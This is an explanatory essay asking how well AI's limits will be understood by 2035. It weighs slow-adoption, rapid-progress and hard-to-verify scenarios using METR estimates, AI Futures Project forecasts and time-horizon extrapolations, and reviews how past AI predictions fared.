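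These are opinions, and neither writer gave a probability. An earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *As AI Spreads, Experts Predict the Best and Worst Changes*, asked about digital life in 2035. Neither survey asked directly whether the limits of AI would be known, and nobody else seems to have asked.

Three broader expectations about AI bear on how well the limits may be known by 2035. Their supporters mostly wrote about jobs, research or safety, so the implications described here are partly inference.

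### Slow spread, with limits learned in use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

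Products for high-stakes work also take a long time to become reliable. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could put them in more realistic traffic only as they became safer, and needed data from that traffic to improve them further. Some faults appear only in real use. For example, a test of one car would not have revealed the problem described in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, in which Waymo's cars began honking at one another at night after they crowded into the same parking lot.

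Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so this learning has to happen separately in each industry and sometimes each company. On this view, people in 2035 should know AI's limits best in the jobs where they have used it longest.

One objection is that people have adopted AI unusually fast. About 40% of US adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a free chatbot is a much smaller step than buying a computer, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people use each.

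A more serious problem for the inference about limits is that models keep changing, so what people learn by using them goes out of date. A bank that takes five years to adopt an agent may go through many versions of it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, but that argument is about economic effects.

Their later writing allows for faster change. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) says the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect abilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers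 that leading agents produced.

### Fast change, with maps that expire

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicted on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

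Their main evidence is a study by METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of many tests, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% interval for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about question difficulty give 1.1 to 2.9.

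METR guessed that AI now causes about 80% of the extra speed. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

If models improve by 29 points a year, a trial that takes six months to publish will describe models about 14 points behind the newest ones. Gaining 14 points used to take about a year. At the faster rate, a detailed description of what models can do would be out of date before most users had read it.

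The evidence has gaps. METR's public report omits the details behind its conclusion that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and METR calls the 80% figure a guess. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from early 2027 to mid-2028, but most rely on METR's estimate or on reports from AI companies and their staff, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. The index also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable results, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that progress on such tests is rapid.

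Even if Lifland and colleagues are right, some descriptions of models' limits may stay correct longer than others, since reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy. For example, a warning that models sometimes misread pictures may stay correct longer than a list of the hardest tasks they can do.

### Work that people can't check

A third possibility is that models become better than the people who test them. Jerome Glenn, a futurist whose essay also appears in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection, warns that without effective licensing, forms of AI beyond human understanding could emerge. Glenn doesn't discuss how testers would lose track of such systems, but recent tests suggest one way this could happen.

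To find a limit, someone has to recognise a failure. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and expert graders misjudge 5% of the answers they read. The graders will catch 19 of the 20 errors but also reject about 49 right answers. They will report an error rate of 6.8% instead of 2%, and most of the answers they list as failures will be right. If the model improves further, right answers will make up an even larger share of that list.

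This is most likely where nobody can look up the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that there is no single correct way to prepare a legal filing and reasonable people disagree about strategy.

But checking is often much easier than doing. A computer can check a proof written in Lean, and an accountant can compare a total with the bank statement. Many other mistakes become obvious later, when a program crashes or a judge rejects a citation. People could also still test models on simple tasks, so in 2035 they might know which easy tasks a model fails without knowing the hardest ones it can do.

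### The case for wide error bars

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini thinks nobody should be confident about any such forecast. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) would not be surprised if language models could do most economically useful cognitive work better than human experts within three to five years. Carlini would also not be surprised if, after five years, they had only become cheaper and somewhat better.

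Carlini knows of no law that limits language models the way physical laws keep a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, only a series of claimed limits that models later passed. The proofs about transformers are somewhat like such laws, but Carlini notes that models can get around the limit on computation per token by writing out their steps.

Fast growth can also end for reasons unrelated to the technology. NASA's share of the US federal budget rose about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, and people walked on the moon in 1969. Within a few more years the share had halved. Someone extrapolating from the 1960s would have expected a moon base. Spending on language models has also grown quickly, and it could fall if investors lose patience.

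Carlini wrote this in March 2025, a week before starting work at Anthropic. Progress since then has been closer to the faster scenario, but that doesn't rule out a plateau before 2035.

### Extrapolating a time horizon

Suppose the best agent had a 50% time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. January 2035 is 98 months later. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will then be

40 hours × 2^(98/d)

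With 2,000 hours in a working year, this gives:

| Doubling time | Horizon in January 2035 |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 3 million working years |
| 4 months | About 470,000 working years |
| 5 months | About 16,000 working years |
| 7 months | About 330 working years |
| 12 months | About 6 working years |

METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, but its estimate for recent models is 3.6 months. The 2035 horizons these imply differ by a factor of more than 9,000. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4, which is well within the uncertainty, cuts the 2035 horizon by 85%. The starting point matters much less, since a horizon of 100 hours in 2026 would multiply every result by only 2.5.

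Neither METR-based figure is a usable forecast, and a more precise doubling time would not make them usable. METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks that take people less than 30 hours, and nobody can time a person on a task of 330 years. Tasks that long may not exist in METR's sense. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Ajeya Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas a project that takes years is usually a collection of shorter tasks. If agents can do each part and hand it over well, an agent with an 80-hour horizon might complete projects of any size. The horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months.

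The doubling time may also change. It would shorten if AI sped up research, and lengthen if money or computing power ran short. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend will curve upwards. Nobody knows what time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

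Extrapolation works better over short periods and for familiar work. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that trends are often the more reliable guide to tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. A forecast of next year's score on a programming test involves such tasks, but a forecast for 2035 mostly concerns tasks no model has tried.

### How earlier predictions turned out

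Many people have underestimated language models, including people who study them. Until about 2021, Carlini was fairly certain that a program trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs.

Cotra underestimated the speed of progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted a best time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. This estimate was still below the forecast, but with ten months left in the year, Cotra considered 24 hours far too low and guessed more than 100 instead. If the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours, it would reach about 80 hours by the end of the year.

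In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec made a broader prediction that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan replies that nobody has tested this rule, and that researchers mostly discuss the tasks that fit it and pay little attention to tasks that are easy or hard for both people and computers. Object recognition, once a standard example of the rule, improved dramatically around 2012. Moravec was partly right, though, since errors of perception made up most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

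Overestimates go back just as far. The organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards general AI in two months. In the 1970s, according to Carlini, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years.

More recent forecasts are easier to grade because they contain numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered that the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing software,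 rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

The group has since changed its forecasts more than once. In February 2026, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group went back to forecasting its superhuman researcher for 2027. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but revisions this large within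 nine months show that a forecast date in the 2030s deserves little confidence.

These cases don't give an error rate for predictions about AI, because people remember when a new model does a task that someone confidently said AI never would, but nobody regularly reports that models still can't do a task. The cases do show that experts have both overestimated and underestimated progress, sometimes for the same year.

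### Signs to look for before 2035

| Expectation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People learn the limits through long use | Benchmark scores rise much faster than productivity, and users of established products report fewer new kinds of failure | AI automates its own research, and products change too quickly for anyone to gain experience |
| Abilities change too fast to map | By the end of 2027, an AI company prefers AI researchers alone to the best people without AI | Companies still depend on human researchers in 2029, although nobody has deliberately slowed progress |
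| People can't check the best work | Experts miss a growing share of errors that somebody planted in AI reports | Experts' verdicts continue to match what happens later |
| Progress levels off | New models cost far more but are only slightly better, and investment falls | Large gains continue on tests written after the models' release |

The first row can draw on existing measurements. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank match each stage of AI's spread with a measure: benchmarks for methods, trials with users for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later changes in organisations. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research regularly. If expert reviewers began accepting the agents' papers, that would show that the gap between checkable and open-ended work was closing.

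Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A fair forecasting contest would need many events, because either side could win on a single election by luck. If AI beat the human teams, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong that people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, but AI could still spread slowly through the economy.

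To measure how quickly a map of a model's limits goes out of date, testers could keep 1,000 tasks secret and run each new version on them. Suppose one version fails 300 tasks, and the next passes 150 of those but fails 30 that the first passed. The old map is then wrong about 180 tasks, or 18%. It would lead users to rely on the new version for the 30 tasks it now fails, which matters more than making them too cautious about the 150 it now passes. If the number of new failures shrinks with each release, old maps are becoming safer to use, even if abilities are growing quickly.

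Carlini has proposed a simple test for anyone who believes the frontier will stay jagged, with some tasks easy for people but out of reach for models. They can list such tasks now and check in a year or two whether models can do them. Carlini puts the chance that models will succeed at about 70%.

Testers could directly measure how well they know a model's limits in the same way. Before each release, they would write down the chance that the new model completes each of several hundred tasks, then test it on them. If the model completed about 90% of the tasks rated at 90%, and about 20% of those rated at 20%, the testers would know its limits on that kind of work fairly well. Repeating this every year until 2035 would show whether their knowledge was keeping up with the models.
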